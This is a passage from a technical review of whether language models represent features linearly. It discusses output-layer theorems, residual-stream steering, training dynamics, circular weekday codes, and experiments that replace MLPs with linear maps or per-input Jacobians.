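This does not follow, because the theorem constrains only the inner product with w. Suppose w = (1, 0) and two texts about France have activations (1, 5) and (1, −3). Both have an inner product of 1 with w, but they point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.87. The proof rules out such cases by assuming that a token like "France" expresses little besides its own feature, which is a claim about trained models that needs testing.

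They tested it in LLaMA3-8B by comparing the name of a class with phrases that imply the class without naming it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In each attention head, they measured whether the name's activation was more similar to the average phrase from its own class than to those from other classes. It was in 97.6% of heads for animals, 91.5% for countries, 89.6% for emotions and 86.0% for cartoon characters. (These figures come from the paper's plots; its text gives a range of 89.6–98.6%.)

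Classifying individual phrases by the same directions is a stricter test than checking whether they are closer on average, and the results were weaker. The best head for each task correctly classified 84% of animal phrases, 83% of country phrases and 52% of emotion phrases. LLaMA3-8B identified 99.7% of the animals when the researchers scored each class name as a continuation of the text, so the model had information that the names' directions didn't capture. The gap was larger in GPT-2 Small, which has the same linear interfaces. Its text output picked the right one of six emotions 50% of the time, but the names' directions were right 17% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Names often give a useful direction in larger models, but the architecture evidently doesn't guarantee this.

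### Replacing the linear output layer

If linear output layers cause linear structure, removing one should allow other solutions. Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 with an MLP in place of the unembedding. The MLP reached about 95% validation accuracy. A linear probe on the same activations, trained so that it couldn't influence the network, reached only about 20%, though guessing would give about 1%. The linear probe also succeeded on some random seeds, where the network arranged the numbers around a circle, as networks trained on modular arithmetic often do.

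A linear output layer with 95% accuracy would itself have been an equally accurate linear probe, so no experiment is needed to show linear readability in that case. The experiment shows that training doesn't reliably make features linearly readable when nothing requires it. This is a problem for applying the theorem to the middle layers of a transformer, where later MLPs, normalisation steps and attention patterns all process the activations nonlinearly. The middle layers are more like the network with an MLP at its output than like the last layer of an ordinary model. However, the evidence comes from one small network on one task, and language models may behave differently.

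### The residual stream as a sum

Another architectural argument starts from the residual stream, which is often called linear because each layer adds its output to it. In the note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt asks what it is supposed to be linear in. Write A_j and M_j for the outputs of attention and the MLP in layer j, and h_0 for the embedding. The activation after layer ℓ is

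h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (A_j + M_j), summed over j = 1 to ℓ.

This is linear in the layer outputs, each with a coefficient of 1. But steering does not change one term and hold the others fixed. If a researcher adds v after layer q, layer q + 1 receives h_q + v instead of h_q, so its outputs change. The next layer then receives both v and those changes, and so on. With primes marking the new outputs, the activation becomes

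h′_ℓ = h_q + v + Σ (A′_j + M′_j), with the sum from j = q + 1 to ℓ.

Subtracting the original activation gives the effect of steering:

h′_ℓ − h_ℓ = v + Σ (A′_j − A_j + M′_j − M_j).

Only the v at the front is the same for every input. The MLPs, normalisation and, to a lesser extent, attention to other positions make the rest depend on the activations that the later layers receive. If v raises a score by 1.0 directly and the later layers change it by −0.3 on one text and −1.4 on another, the total effect is +0.7 on the first and −0.4 on the second.

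Hewitt also points out that this kind of linearity doesn't depend on residual connections, because without them the activation is still a weighted sum of all earlier layer outputs, with a coefficient of 1 for the latest and 0 for the others. But residual connections matter for steering, because they are why v appears unchanged in the last formula. As with a single MLP, the effect of v is consistent if the later changes are small enough, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that they are.

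His reply to the idea that each layer reads the residual stream linearly also applies to the argument from linear interfaces. An MLP begins with a matrix multiplication, but a function that starts this way "is no more linear for it". For the same reason, the logit lens has no special validity before anyone tests it. It applies the unembedding to a middle-layer activation to estimate which word the model will output.

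Hewitt accepts that the logits are linear in the final normalised activation and that additive edits to earlier activations often work in practice. He suggests that residual connections may help gradient descent learn functions for which such edits work. But he wants researchers to justify steering by its results rather than by the architecture.

Tian, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Principal Paths*, give conditions under which a direction changes little from one layer to the next. They take pairs of texts that differ only in one concept, compute the difference between the two activations of each pair, and find the direction that accounts for most of these differences. To first order, a layer multiplies each pair's difference by the layer's Jacobian for that pair. They prove that the main direction rotates little if this approximation is good, the direction clearly dominates the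 others, the average Jacobian hardly turns it, and the deviations of individual Jacobians from the average are small or scattered.

Tian and colleagues present these as conditions to be measured, "rather than a structural consequence of the architecture", which agrees with Hewitt. Even small rotations can add up. Three degrees per layer over 32 layers could produce a total rotation of 96 degrees in the worst case, or about 17 degrees if the rotations were independent. Tian and colleagues later derive linear representations in the last layer by assuming that the input embeddings already contain one concept direction shared by all tokens. As with communicable features, the argument assumes much of what it concludes.

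### What training rewards

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, look for the cause of shared directions in the next-token loss and gradient descent. In their model of language, each token has a yes-or-no value for each of several concepts, such as royal and female. A context fixes some of these values and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The network learns a vector f(d) for each type of context d and a vector g(c) for each token c, and predicts the next token by applying a softmax to the inner products of these vectors.

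Let Δ_c be the difference between the vectors of two tokens that differ only in gender, such as "queen" minus "king". The inner product f(d) · Δ_c is the log-odds of the female token over the male one. Suppose it equals the same constant k in every context that leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts are. For two such differences, Δ_c and Δ_c′, we then have

f(d) · (Δ_c − Δ_c′) = k − k = 0

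for all of these contexts. The two differences can therefore disagree only in directions that none of these contexts use, and are otherwise identical. The assumption holds if the concepts are independent, but in real text they aren't. The odds of "she" over "he" are different after a sentence about a nurse and a sentence about a bricklayer.

The paper's main result therefore drops this assumption and uses gradient descent instead. If a context fixes gender, tokens of the wrong gender should have a probability of zero, and a softmax can approach zero only if the inner products keep growing. Taking this part of the loss alone, and holding the context vectors fixed, each Δ_c minimises

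exp(−Δ_c · f_on) + exp(Δ_c · f_off),

where f_on and f_off are the vectors for contexts that fix the concept as present or absent. This amounts to a classification problem with two data points. Gradient descent on such a loss is known to converge towards the direction that separates the points by the widest margin, which depends only on f_on and f_off. Because those two points are the same for every pair of tokens, all the differences end up pointing the same way. If the context vectors are trained as well, from orthogonal starting vectors of equal length, the difference f_on − f_off also comes to point that way.

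In simulations that trained on the full set of predictions with three to seven concepts, average cosine similarities were between 0.97 and 1.00. The fit was much looser in real models. In LLaMA-2, the average difference between French and Spanish contexts aligned better with differences between related words than with differences between unrelated words, but Jiang and colleagues describe the alignment as partial. Their theory models a table of vectors feeding a softmax, without layers, so it applies to the final activation.

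Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, find that perfect alignment depends on the data. They study objects with a shape and a colour, and measure the cosine similarity α between the direction from circle to square among red objects and the same direction among blue ones. In other words, α measures how far the two colours share a shape direction. For a two-layer linear network trained to minimise squared error, under some symmetry assumptions, they prove that α converges to

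α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

Here ν_x is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour in the inputs, divided by the strength of shape alone, and ν_y is the same ratio for the training targets. If the targets label shape and colour separately, ν_y is zero and α is 1, as earlier theories predicted. With ν_x = 0.25 and ν_y = 1, α falls to 0.33. If the product of the two ratios exceeds 1, α is negative, so the direction for red objects partly reverses for blue ones. Language has many such interactions. For example, negation changes what "good" implies about a review.

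The same paper relates α to how well a probe transfers. If a probe trained on red objects has a 2.3% error rate on blue ones at α = 1, that rate rises to about 16% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0, with the spread and separation of the blue objects held fixed. The paper also proves that in infinitely wide networks, α is lower after a ReLU or a smooth S-shaped nonlinearity than before it. Yang and colleagues found evidence of this in the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, where removing nonlinearities improved both the alignment and the transfer of linear probes.

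A looser argument is that trained networks are almost linear throughout. Averaging the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same starting point often gives a working model, and a low-rank change to the weights can edit a fact the model has learned. This near-linearity might arise because gradient descent finds nearly linear functions more easily, because ReLU and GELU are close to linear, or because the weights of very large networks change so little during training that a first-order expansion around their starting values describes the network.

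Much of this evidence concerns linearity in the weights, which is different from linearity in the activations. The first-order expansion is linear in the change of weights, but its coefficients are nonlinear functions of the input, so the output's gradients at two texts can still point in opposite directions. The success of linear probes is more relevant, but researchers who search with linear tools will mostly find linear features and may miss the rest.

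### Why middle layers are a puzzle

The theories that guarantee a shared direction mostly apply to the last layer, but in experiments linearity tends to be clearest in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues treat this as an open problem in their survey. Probes and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. Linear probes for places and dates stop improving about halfway through the model. In a study of six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, probing and steering were most effective at the 15th of 28 layers. Several of the nonlinear representations in the survey, such as numbers arranged in a spiral, come from the last layer.

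Part of the puzzle may come from comparing different features. The last-layer theorems concern the relative odds of particular next tokens, such as "queen" and "king". They don't imply that the final activation should represent the sentiment of a whole review, which the model may use in its middle layers but not after it has computed the next word. This would explain why sentiment readings fade near the last layer. It doesn't explain why middle layers represent sentiment linearly, since the later layers that use it are nonlinear.

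### Tokens stored by magnitude

Networks can also store information in ways that no linear probe can read. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent networks to repeat up to nine random tokens from a vocabulary of 30. These networks read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running vector. Networks of every size tested learned the task with 95% to 100% accuracy. The researchers then edited the running vector to try to change chosen tokens in the stored sequence, and checked whether the network repeated the edited sequence.

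They began by looking for a separate linear subspace for each position, and then for each pair of neighbouring tokens. Both failed in the smallest networks. What worked there was to give each token one vector and each position a different scale, so that the running vector is a sum of token vectors at decreasing sizes. The authors call this an onion representation. The accuracy of the edits was as follows:

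| Size of the running vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| One scale per position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

A two-token example shows why linear probes fail. Let token a be (1, 0) and token b be (0, 1), and multiply the second token in the sequence by 0.1. The sequences bb, ba, ab and aa become (0, 1.1), (0.1, 1), (1, 0.1) and (1.1, 0). These four points lie on a straight line in that order, and their second tokens are b, a, b and a. No single threshold can separate the a's from the b's, so no linear probe can read the second token. A network can still recover it by reading the first token, subtracting its vector and reading what remains. The trained networks do something similar when they repeat a sequence,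 because each token they produce comes back as input.

Yet adding 0.1(a − b) = (0.1, −0.1) changes the second token from b to a whatever the first token is, turning ab into aa and bb into ba. The code therefore has a shared direction for steering but none for reading. The strength of the edit also matters, because adding ten times as much to bb gives ab, which changes the first token instead. The edits that worked in the trained networks likewise depended on the position and on the old and new tokens, but not on the rest of the sequence.

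This refutes the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis for small recurrent networks. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the larger networks did develop linear subspaces and the study did not test transformers. Csordás and colleagues suggest that large language models might face similar pressure to compress, since they must fit a huge number of features into a comparatively small residual stream.

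### Days and months on a circle

Unlike onion representations, the circles of days and months that Engels and colleagues found come from transformers. The researchers asked models questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B scored 29 and 143. To test whether the models used the circle, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to the point

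(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)),

where k is the number of the day. They then moved this point to a different day and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has circles, but it got only 8 and 10 questions right, so having a circle doesn't mean that a model can use it.

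The code is linear in that two fixed directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine, give the day's position in every prompt. However, it has no fixed direction for "one day later". With Monday at angle zero, the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), while the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87). The cosine similarity of the two steps is −0.90, and adding Monday's step to Thursday moves it back towards Wednesday. The seven steps form a closed loop, so they add up to zero, and no vector has a positive inner product with all of them. Even averaged over the seven days, adding a fixed vector produces no net movement around the circle. A fixed matrix that rotates the plane by a seventh of a turn does move every day forward by one.

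The same thing happens if we fix the answer and vary the question. To make "Friday" more likely, we have to push the starting day towards Wednesday when the question asks for two days later, and towards Monday when it asks for four days later. In an idealised model that scores "Friday" by how close the starting day is to the right one, the gradient on the circle therefore rotates with the number of days in the question. The gradients for all seven possible numbers sum to zero, so zero lies in their convex hull and there is no shared direction.

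Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, and took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute that in *Spokes, not a Ring*. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved a day's position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. Steering up to halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length along a separate early-to-late direction, outside the circle, consistently changed it by one to two hours across 12 prompts, so time of day seems to have its own direction.

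Gupta and colleagues also tested whether context rotates the circle. They took 16-token excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and replaced that weekday with each of the other six. Activations for the same day had a typical spread across excerpts of 0.65 times the circle's radius. Subtracting each excerpt's average over the seven days reduced the spread to 0.23 times the radius. Context therefore mostly shifts the circle without turning it, so the difference between Monday and Tuesday is roughly the same vector in different texts. A probe with a fixed threshold can still misclassify inputs when the circle shifts.

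The effect of a small step was much less uniform. When the researchers moved the activation around the circle at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day of the week but changed quickly in between. The Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28 showed the same pattern, with seven regions of low sensitivity centred on the days. Moving the activation at layer 28, close to the output, gave a smoother response. A small step from Monday towards Tuesday at layer 2 may therefore have almost no effect, although the full step changes the day.

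## How close trained networks are to linear

GELU networks can be almost linear or strongly nonlinear. The architecture and theories of training don't tell us which to expect, so researchers have measured trained models. They use the word "linear" in two ways. Some fit a single linear map to many inputs and measure how much using it worsens the model's performance. Others compute a new linear map for each input that reproduces the output exactly. If an MLP were equal to one linear map W plus a constant, the gradient of its output along a direction u would be Wᵀu for every input, so all inputs would share that gradient direction. Computing a separate map for each input doesn't guarantee a shared direction, because the maps can differ.

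### One linear map in place of an MLP

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced MLPs with linear maps in six language models. For each layer tested, Balogh recorded the MLP's inputs and outputs at 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, then used ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) to find the matrix W and vector b for which Wx + b best predicted the output from the input x. Balogh then ran the model on other Wikipedia text with Wx + b in place of the MLP and measured the rise in perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, where a token's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it.

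| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | +1.6% (layer 8) | +12.3% (layer 23) |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | +0.4% (layer 5) | +3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | +8.6% (layer 5) | +118% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | +3.1% (layer 12) | +29% (layer 6) |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | +7.4% (layer 6) | +32% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | +1.9% (layer 10) | +513% (layer 0) |

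Layer numbers start at zero. The GPT-2 Medium figures leave out layer 0, which Balogh calls catastrophic to replace. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers whose replacement worsens performance by less than 4%, but this isn't true of the layers tested in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B. Balogh attributes the gap between the two families to GPT-2 running attention before the MLP, while Pythia runs them in parallel, which may leave more of the computation to the MLP. Comparing the two families can't confirm this because they also differ in other ways.

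Replacing an MLP with a linear approximation can leave a model's performance almost unchanged either because the MLP is nearly linear or because the model hardly needs its output. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, distinguishes these cases by also measuring how much of the variance in the MLP's output the best linear map explains on held-out tokens. Across all twelve layers of three small models, this R² ranged from 0.22 in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small to 0.996 in layer 2 of the same model. In layer 1, it was 0.95 for GPT-2 Small but 0.45 for Pythia-160M, which has the same width and also uses GELU, so the activation function doesn't determine how linear a trained MLP is.

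A linear map that fit a layer well could still raise perplexity more than one that fit worse. In llama-160M, the map for layer 0 explained 96% of the variance, but using it raised perplexity by 76 points, from about 41. In GPT-2 Small, the map for layer 0 explained only 79% of the variance, but using it raised perplexity by only 2.6 points. R² also gives most weight to the output entries that vary most, and a few entries in transformers vary far more than the rest. In GPT-2 Small's layer 2, where the overall R² was 0.996, the median entry had an R² of just 0.16. Nearly all of the high score came from a single output direction, so it is weak evidence about any other direction.

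The best linear fit also depends on the distribution of the inputs. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives formulas for the best linear and quadratic fits to an MLP when its inputs follow a normal distribution. For one GELU neuron with a standard normal input z, the best line is z/2 + 0.28, which explains 72% of the variance. Moving the mean of z to 2 raises the same neuron's best slope from 0.5 to 1.03, and moving it to −2 lowers the slope to −0.03.

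Whipp repeated the measurements on *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles. The pattern of R² across layers had correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 with the Wikipedia results, so a layer that is nearly linear on one kind of text tends to be nearly linear on others. But Whipp fitted new maps to each text, so the result doesn't show whether the same linear map works on all of them.

### Small average costs and large individual errors

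Perplexity depends on the average loss, so it can rise only slightly even when errors on some tokens are large. If a linear map changes nothing for 99% of tokens but cuts the probability of the correct token to 37% of its former value for the rest, the average loss rises by 0.01 and perplexity by about 1%. Balogh's measurements are skewed in this way. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase in loss was 0.003, but the 95th percentile was 0.45, which means that the correct token lost more than a third of its probability in one case out of twenty.

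A linear approximation can get the sign of an effect wrong on some inputs. Suppose an MLP computes the product xy, where x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and y is +1 in most texts but −1 in the 1% that contain a negation. The best linear map is 0.98x, which explains 96% of the variance. This map predicts that raising x always raises the output, but in texts with a negation, raising x lowers the MLP's output.

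A straight line can fit a function closely and still have the wrong slope at many ordinary inputs. The function x + 0.1 sin(50x) never differs from x by more than 0.1, and for standard normal inputs a straight line explains 99.5% of its variance. Yet its slope varies between −4 and 6 and is negative at about 44% of inputs, even though increasing x by more than 0.2 always raises the output. Replacement experiments are therefore better evidence about the effects of large steps than about gradients. The weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B is a milder case of this mismatch, since small steps near each day did almost nothing but a full step changed the day.

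Balogh trained a gate, a logistic regression on the MLP's input, to predict which tokens need the full MLP and send the rest through the linear map. In GPT-2 Medium, gates sent 25–56% of tokens through the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%. Yet given one token that needed the MLP more and one that needed it less, a gate ranked them correctly only 54–61% of the time. These mistakes did little harm because, for most tokens, using the linear map makes the model's predictions almost no worse. At 4 of the 23 layers, the gated model had lower perplexity than the original, by at most 0.10%. Since Balogh chose the best of several gates at each layer, gains this small may be due to chance.

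The tokens that needed nonlinearity varied from one set of texts to another. At layer 12, Balogh listed 221 tokens for which the linear map did much worse than the MLP on average in one set of Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that also appeared in other articles, the linear map still did much worse on only 47, and it did better than the MLP on 40. The correlation between the tokens' average gaps in the first set and in the other articles was 0.041, and with passages of fiction it was −0.062. Some of this drop is expected, because some averages came from as few as ten occurrences, and tokens picked for extreme averages usually look less extreme in new data.

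In a more direct test, Balogh gave one gate only the token's embedding and another only what the earlier layers had added to it. At layer 23, the embedding gate ranked 56.7% of pairs correctly and the context gate 60.5%, compared with 60.9% for a gate with both. At layers 1 and 12, the embedding and context gates' accuracies were within one percentage point of each other, so the paper's conclusion that token identity adds nothing is too strong for those layers. Still, no list of words predicts where the linear map will fail, so a test of directions that covers the whole vocabulary can miss the contexts in which the nonlinearity determines the output.

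Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, deleted the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, which raised perplexity by 16.9%. The increase was 10.1% at tokens where seven particular neurons were all active, and 43.3% at the roughly 2% of tokens where none were. By the paper's figures, that 2% accounts for only about 5% of the total increase in loss, so ordinary tokens also rely on this MLP. Balogh calls the MLP's work at tokens with all seven neurons active "noise", which is hard to reconcile with the 10.1% increase in perplexity when it is removed. The seven-neuron pattern did not appear in GPT-2 Medium or Large.

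Simple corrections to the linear map don't help much either. Balogh took the tokens where the linear map was furthest off and fitted polynomials of degree two to seven to the errors. The polynomials explained at most 6% of the variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. Whipp added products of features to the linear map, using sixteen pairs of directions learned from the data, and R² rose by less than 0.01 in the typical layer. These products should have helped more if the errors came mostly from a few pairs of interacting features, as in the negation example. Real MLPs probably combine many weak interactions, which makes it harder to guess which feature to vary when looking for a reversal.

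### Replacing several layers at once

Each of layers 4 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium costs at most 2.5% to replace. If these costs simply compounded, replacing all twelve would raise perplexity by at most 34%. When Balogh replaced all twelve at once, it rose by 246%. Replacing layers 10 to 13 should have cost at most 10% by the same reckoning, but cost 17.9%. (The single-layer and multi-layer experiments used different test settings, so the comparison is rough.)

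Replacing several MLPs with linear maps doesn't raise the loss by the sum of the increases from replacing each one alone, for several reasons. Balogh fitted each map to activations from the intact model, so once earlier MLPs are replaced too, the map receives inputs unlike those it was fitted to. The errors also accumulate in the residual stream. If loss grows with the square of the error, two equal errors in the same direction raise it four times as much as one, while two equal errors in opposite directions cancel. An intact MLP in a later layer might also have corrected an error that a linear map passes along. For similar reasons, a steering vector's overall effect can vary a lot between inputs even if each later layer on its own is nearly linear.

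Fine-tuning lowers perplexity even when no MLP is replaced, so it can hide the increase in perplexity caused by replacing MLPs with linear maps. Balogh replaced the MLPs in layers 10 to 13, trained the rest of the model on Wikipedia text, and got a perplexity 10.2% below the original model's. Balogh concluded that the removed MLPs had been "actively harmful". With further training, the linearised model reached 13.5% below the original, but a control that kept all its MLPs reached 14.8% below. Only a version that used gates to blend each MLP with its linear map did better than the control, reaching 17.3% below with the same amount of training compute. That version still used the MLPs, with an average weight of 36%, so its result is evidence that blending helps but doesn't show that the MLPs did harm. Whipp ran a similar control on a single layer of GPT-2 Small. Fine-tuning the MLP's replacements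 lowered perplexity by up to 17 points, but fine-tuning the original MLP lowered it by 21.

In the same experiment, replacing the four layers raised perplexity by 17.9% on Wikipedia and by 36.7% on LAMBADA, a set of passages from novels, before any fine-tuning. Nearly all of the final 38.6% increase on LAMBADA was therefore present before the fine-tuning on Wikipedia text that Balogh blames for it. A likelier cause is that the linear maps fit fiction less well because they were derived from Wikipedia activations. LAMBADA may instead need these MLPs more, since it tests whether a model can use a long context. Fitting new maps to fiction would show which explanation is right.

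### An exact linear map for each input

Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, takes the opposite approach and computes a new linear map for every prompt. The method relies on the fact that each nonlinear step in a transformer multiplies something linear by a factor that depends on the input. Golden runs the model on a prompt, records these factors and then treats them as constants:

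- With the measure of a vector's size frozen, normalisation is multiplication by a constant.
- With Φ(z) frozen, a GELU neuron multiplies its input z by a fixed number. In a gated unit, freezing the curved factor leaves the other factor, which is linear.
- With the attention weights frozen, the mix of vectors from different positions is linear.

In models whose linear layers add no constants, every remaining step is multiplication by a fixed matrix or addition of two such products. The whole network then reduces to one matrix for each input token:

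y = Σ J_i x_i,

where x_i is the embedding of token i and y is the vector from which the model predicts the next token. Golden obtains the matrices J_i by differentiating the network with the recorded factors held constant. The result is called the detached Jacobian, after the software command that excludes a quantity from differentiation. In Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, it reproduced y with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, which is about the rounding error of the arithmetic. An earlier version of the work, Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, used lower numerical precision and had an error of about 10⁻⁶. The ordinary Jacobian, multiplied by the embeddings, came nowhere near the output.

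A single GELU neuron, which computes zΦ(z), shows why the match is exact. At z = 1, Φ(z) is 0.841, so freezing it gives the linear map 0.841z. This map matches GELU at z = 1 because freezing Φ(z) at its current value doesn't change the current output. At z = −1, the same map gives −0.841, but GELU gives −0.159. Freezing Φ(z) there gives a different map, 0.159z, which is exact at z = −1. The match would be just as exact in a network with random weights, so it confirms that the code froze the right factors but isn't evidence that the network is close to linear.

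The exact map can also mispredict the effect of a change. At z = −1, the frozen neuron has a slope of +0.159, while GELU's true slope is −0.083, so raising z slightly lowers the output, but the frozen map predicts an increase. It leaves out how the factor Φ(z) changes with z, which the ordinary derivative includes. The ordinary Jacobian is therefore the right one for predicting the effect of steering, at least for small steps, even though it doesn't reproduce the output. The detached Jacobian divides up the output the model has already produced.

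Golden called the models "locally linear" in the first version of the paper but preferred "pointwise" in the later one, because the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input where it was computed and becomes "extremely different" a short distance away.

Other exact rewritings should be interpreted with the same caution. *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) expands a network into a sum of polynomial paths around chosen points, plus a remainder. The remainder is defined as whatever the paths leave out, so the sum is exact for any choice of points. If ReLU is the network's only nonlinearity, the remainder can be zero with first-order paths, but only if the weights on the paths change with the input.

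### Comparing the maps of different inputs

Golden's results suggest that the detached maps vary a lot between inputs. In Llama 3.2 3B, the matrix for the beginning-of-text marker changed when one token was added after it, and changed again when a second was added. Across 100 short phrases, a few directions accounted for most of each matrix's effect, but those directions could differ from one matrix to another.

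In a steering test, Golden computed a detached Jacobian at a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of unrelated prompts, and blended the result into the model's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. The continuation would not have changed if the two prompts had shared a Jacobian, but the Jacobian carried the content of the phrase it was computed for. The published results cover only three prompts, one in each of three models.

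Ordinary Jacobians are more relevant to steering, and they look more alike. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) computed each layer's Jacobian in Gemma-2-2B at the last token of 50 inputs and compared the output directions that each Jacobian amplified most, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. For inputs about different concepts, similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle. For inputs about the same concept, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) likewise found that Jacobians at different tokens amplify similar directions in trained models but not in untrained ones. For Jacobians that measure one token's effect on another, the similarity varied between token pairs.

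These scores can't establish that a direction has the same effect on different inputs. The score that Skifstad and colleagues use ignores signs, so a Jacobian and its negative would get a perfect 1, even though every direction has opposite effects under the two. It also compares only a layer's output directions, not its input directions. Two inputs could therefore score highly even if the same steering vector produced quite different changes. Part of the similarity may come from the residual connection, which adds the same identity matrix to every Jacobian.

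Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, define a measure that does register reversals. For a direction v and contexts c, let G_c be the Jacobian from a middle layer to the last one, averaged over later token positions. The context coherence of v is

|average of G_c v| / average of |G_c v|,

where both averages run over contexts. If v has the same effect in every context, the coherence is 1. If it has opposite effects in two equally common contexts, they cancel and the coherence is 0. In four open-weight models, directions differed widely in coherence. The researchers also compared how strongly individual Jacobians and their average stretch different directions, using prompts that ranged from news to Python code, and found that the average could look unlike any of the individual ones. High coherence still permits rare reversals. A direction that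 has an effect of +1 in 99 contexts and −1 in the hundredth has a coherence of 0.98.

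## Linear maps for single factual relations

Averaging the Jacobians of several inputs gives one linear map, which researchers can then test on other inputs. They have tested such maps most thoroughly on factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. To complete "The capital of France is", a language model has to turn its activation at "France" into an output that favours "Paris". If a single linear map described this step for every country, each pair of answers would have one direction that applied to all countries. We could then tell whether the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome" by projecting any country's activation onto that direction and comparing the result with a fixed threshold.

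### Building the map

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, call such a map a linear relational embedding. In their terms, France is the subject and Paris the object. Let s be the activation at the last token of the subject's name, usually in an early or middle layer. Let F(s) be the final-layer activation at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts the next token. F covers everything in between, including all the later attention and MLP steps. For each of eight subjects, the researchers compute F(s_i) and the Jacobian J_i of F at s_i. They then take averages,

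W = average of J_i

b = average of F(s_i) − J_i s_i,

and predict the output for a new subject as

F(s) ≈ βWs + b,

where β is a number they choose by experiment.

Golden's exact maps change with every prompt, but W and b stay fixed, so the map they define can fail on subjects other than the eight used to estimate it. Eight subjects is a small sample for activations with thousands of entries, but each Jacobian contains the derivative of every output entry with respect to every input entry. Linear regression on the same subjects uses only eight pairs of activations, and its predictions matched the model's less often.

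### Why the slope needs scaling

The first-order expansion of F around subject s_i is F(s) ≈ F(s_i) + J_i(s − s_i), and averaging eight such expansions gives Ws + b. The Jacobian already determines how much the output changes per unit step, so the scaling factor β should be 1. If F were linear, all eight expansions would agree and the map would be exact.

Averaged across relations, the map's top answer matched that of GPT-J (6 billion parameters) for 43% of subjects with β = 1 and 59% with β = 2.25. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) found that β = 7 worked best for the same model on a different set of word pairs. Evidently W predicts too small a change. Hernandez and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the predicted change in output between two subjects with the actual change, which was about 2.5 times as large for athletes' sports and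 about 4.2 times as large for capitals.

A function that is flat near each subject and steep in between would produce this mismatch. For example, suppose the function is the S-shaped curve tanh(x) and two subjects lie at x = −1.5 and x = 1.5. The slope at both is 0.18, which predicts a change of 0.54 between them, but the actual change is 1.81. Multiplying the slope by β = 3.3 makes the line pass through both points. The output's response around the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B had a similar shape.

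Hernandez and colleagues suspect normalisation, which discards the overall size of an activation, but averaging could also be responsible. Where the eight Jacobians disagree, averaging partly cancels their differences, so W predicts smaller changes than a typical J_i does. The measured ratios can't separate these causes because they compare the actual change with the change predicted by W, which is already averaged.

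A map with β well above 1 estimates the effect of replacing one subject with another and is no longer a first-order expansion. In the tanh example, it overestimates the effect of a small step at either subject by a factor of 3.3. A good fit is therefore better evidence about large steps than about gradients, as with the MLP replacements.

### Faithfulness, accuracy and causal tests

Hernandez and colleagues measure a map's faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the map and the model give the same top next token. Accuracy would compare the map's token with the correct answer. If a model wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital and the map does too, the map is faithful but inaccurate. They scored only facts that the model got right, so the two measures coincide in their results, but some later studies include the model's mistakes. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators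 in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) uses "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the truth, so its percentages aren't comparable with those from the other studies.

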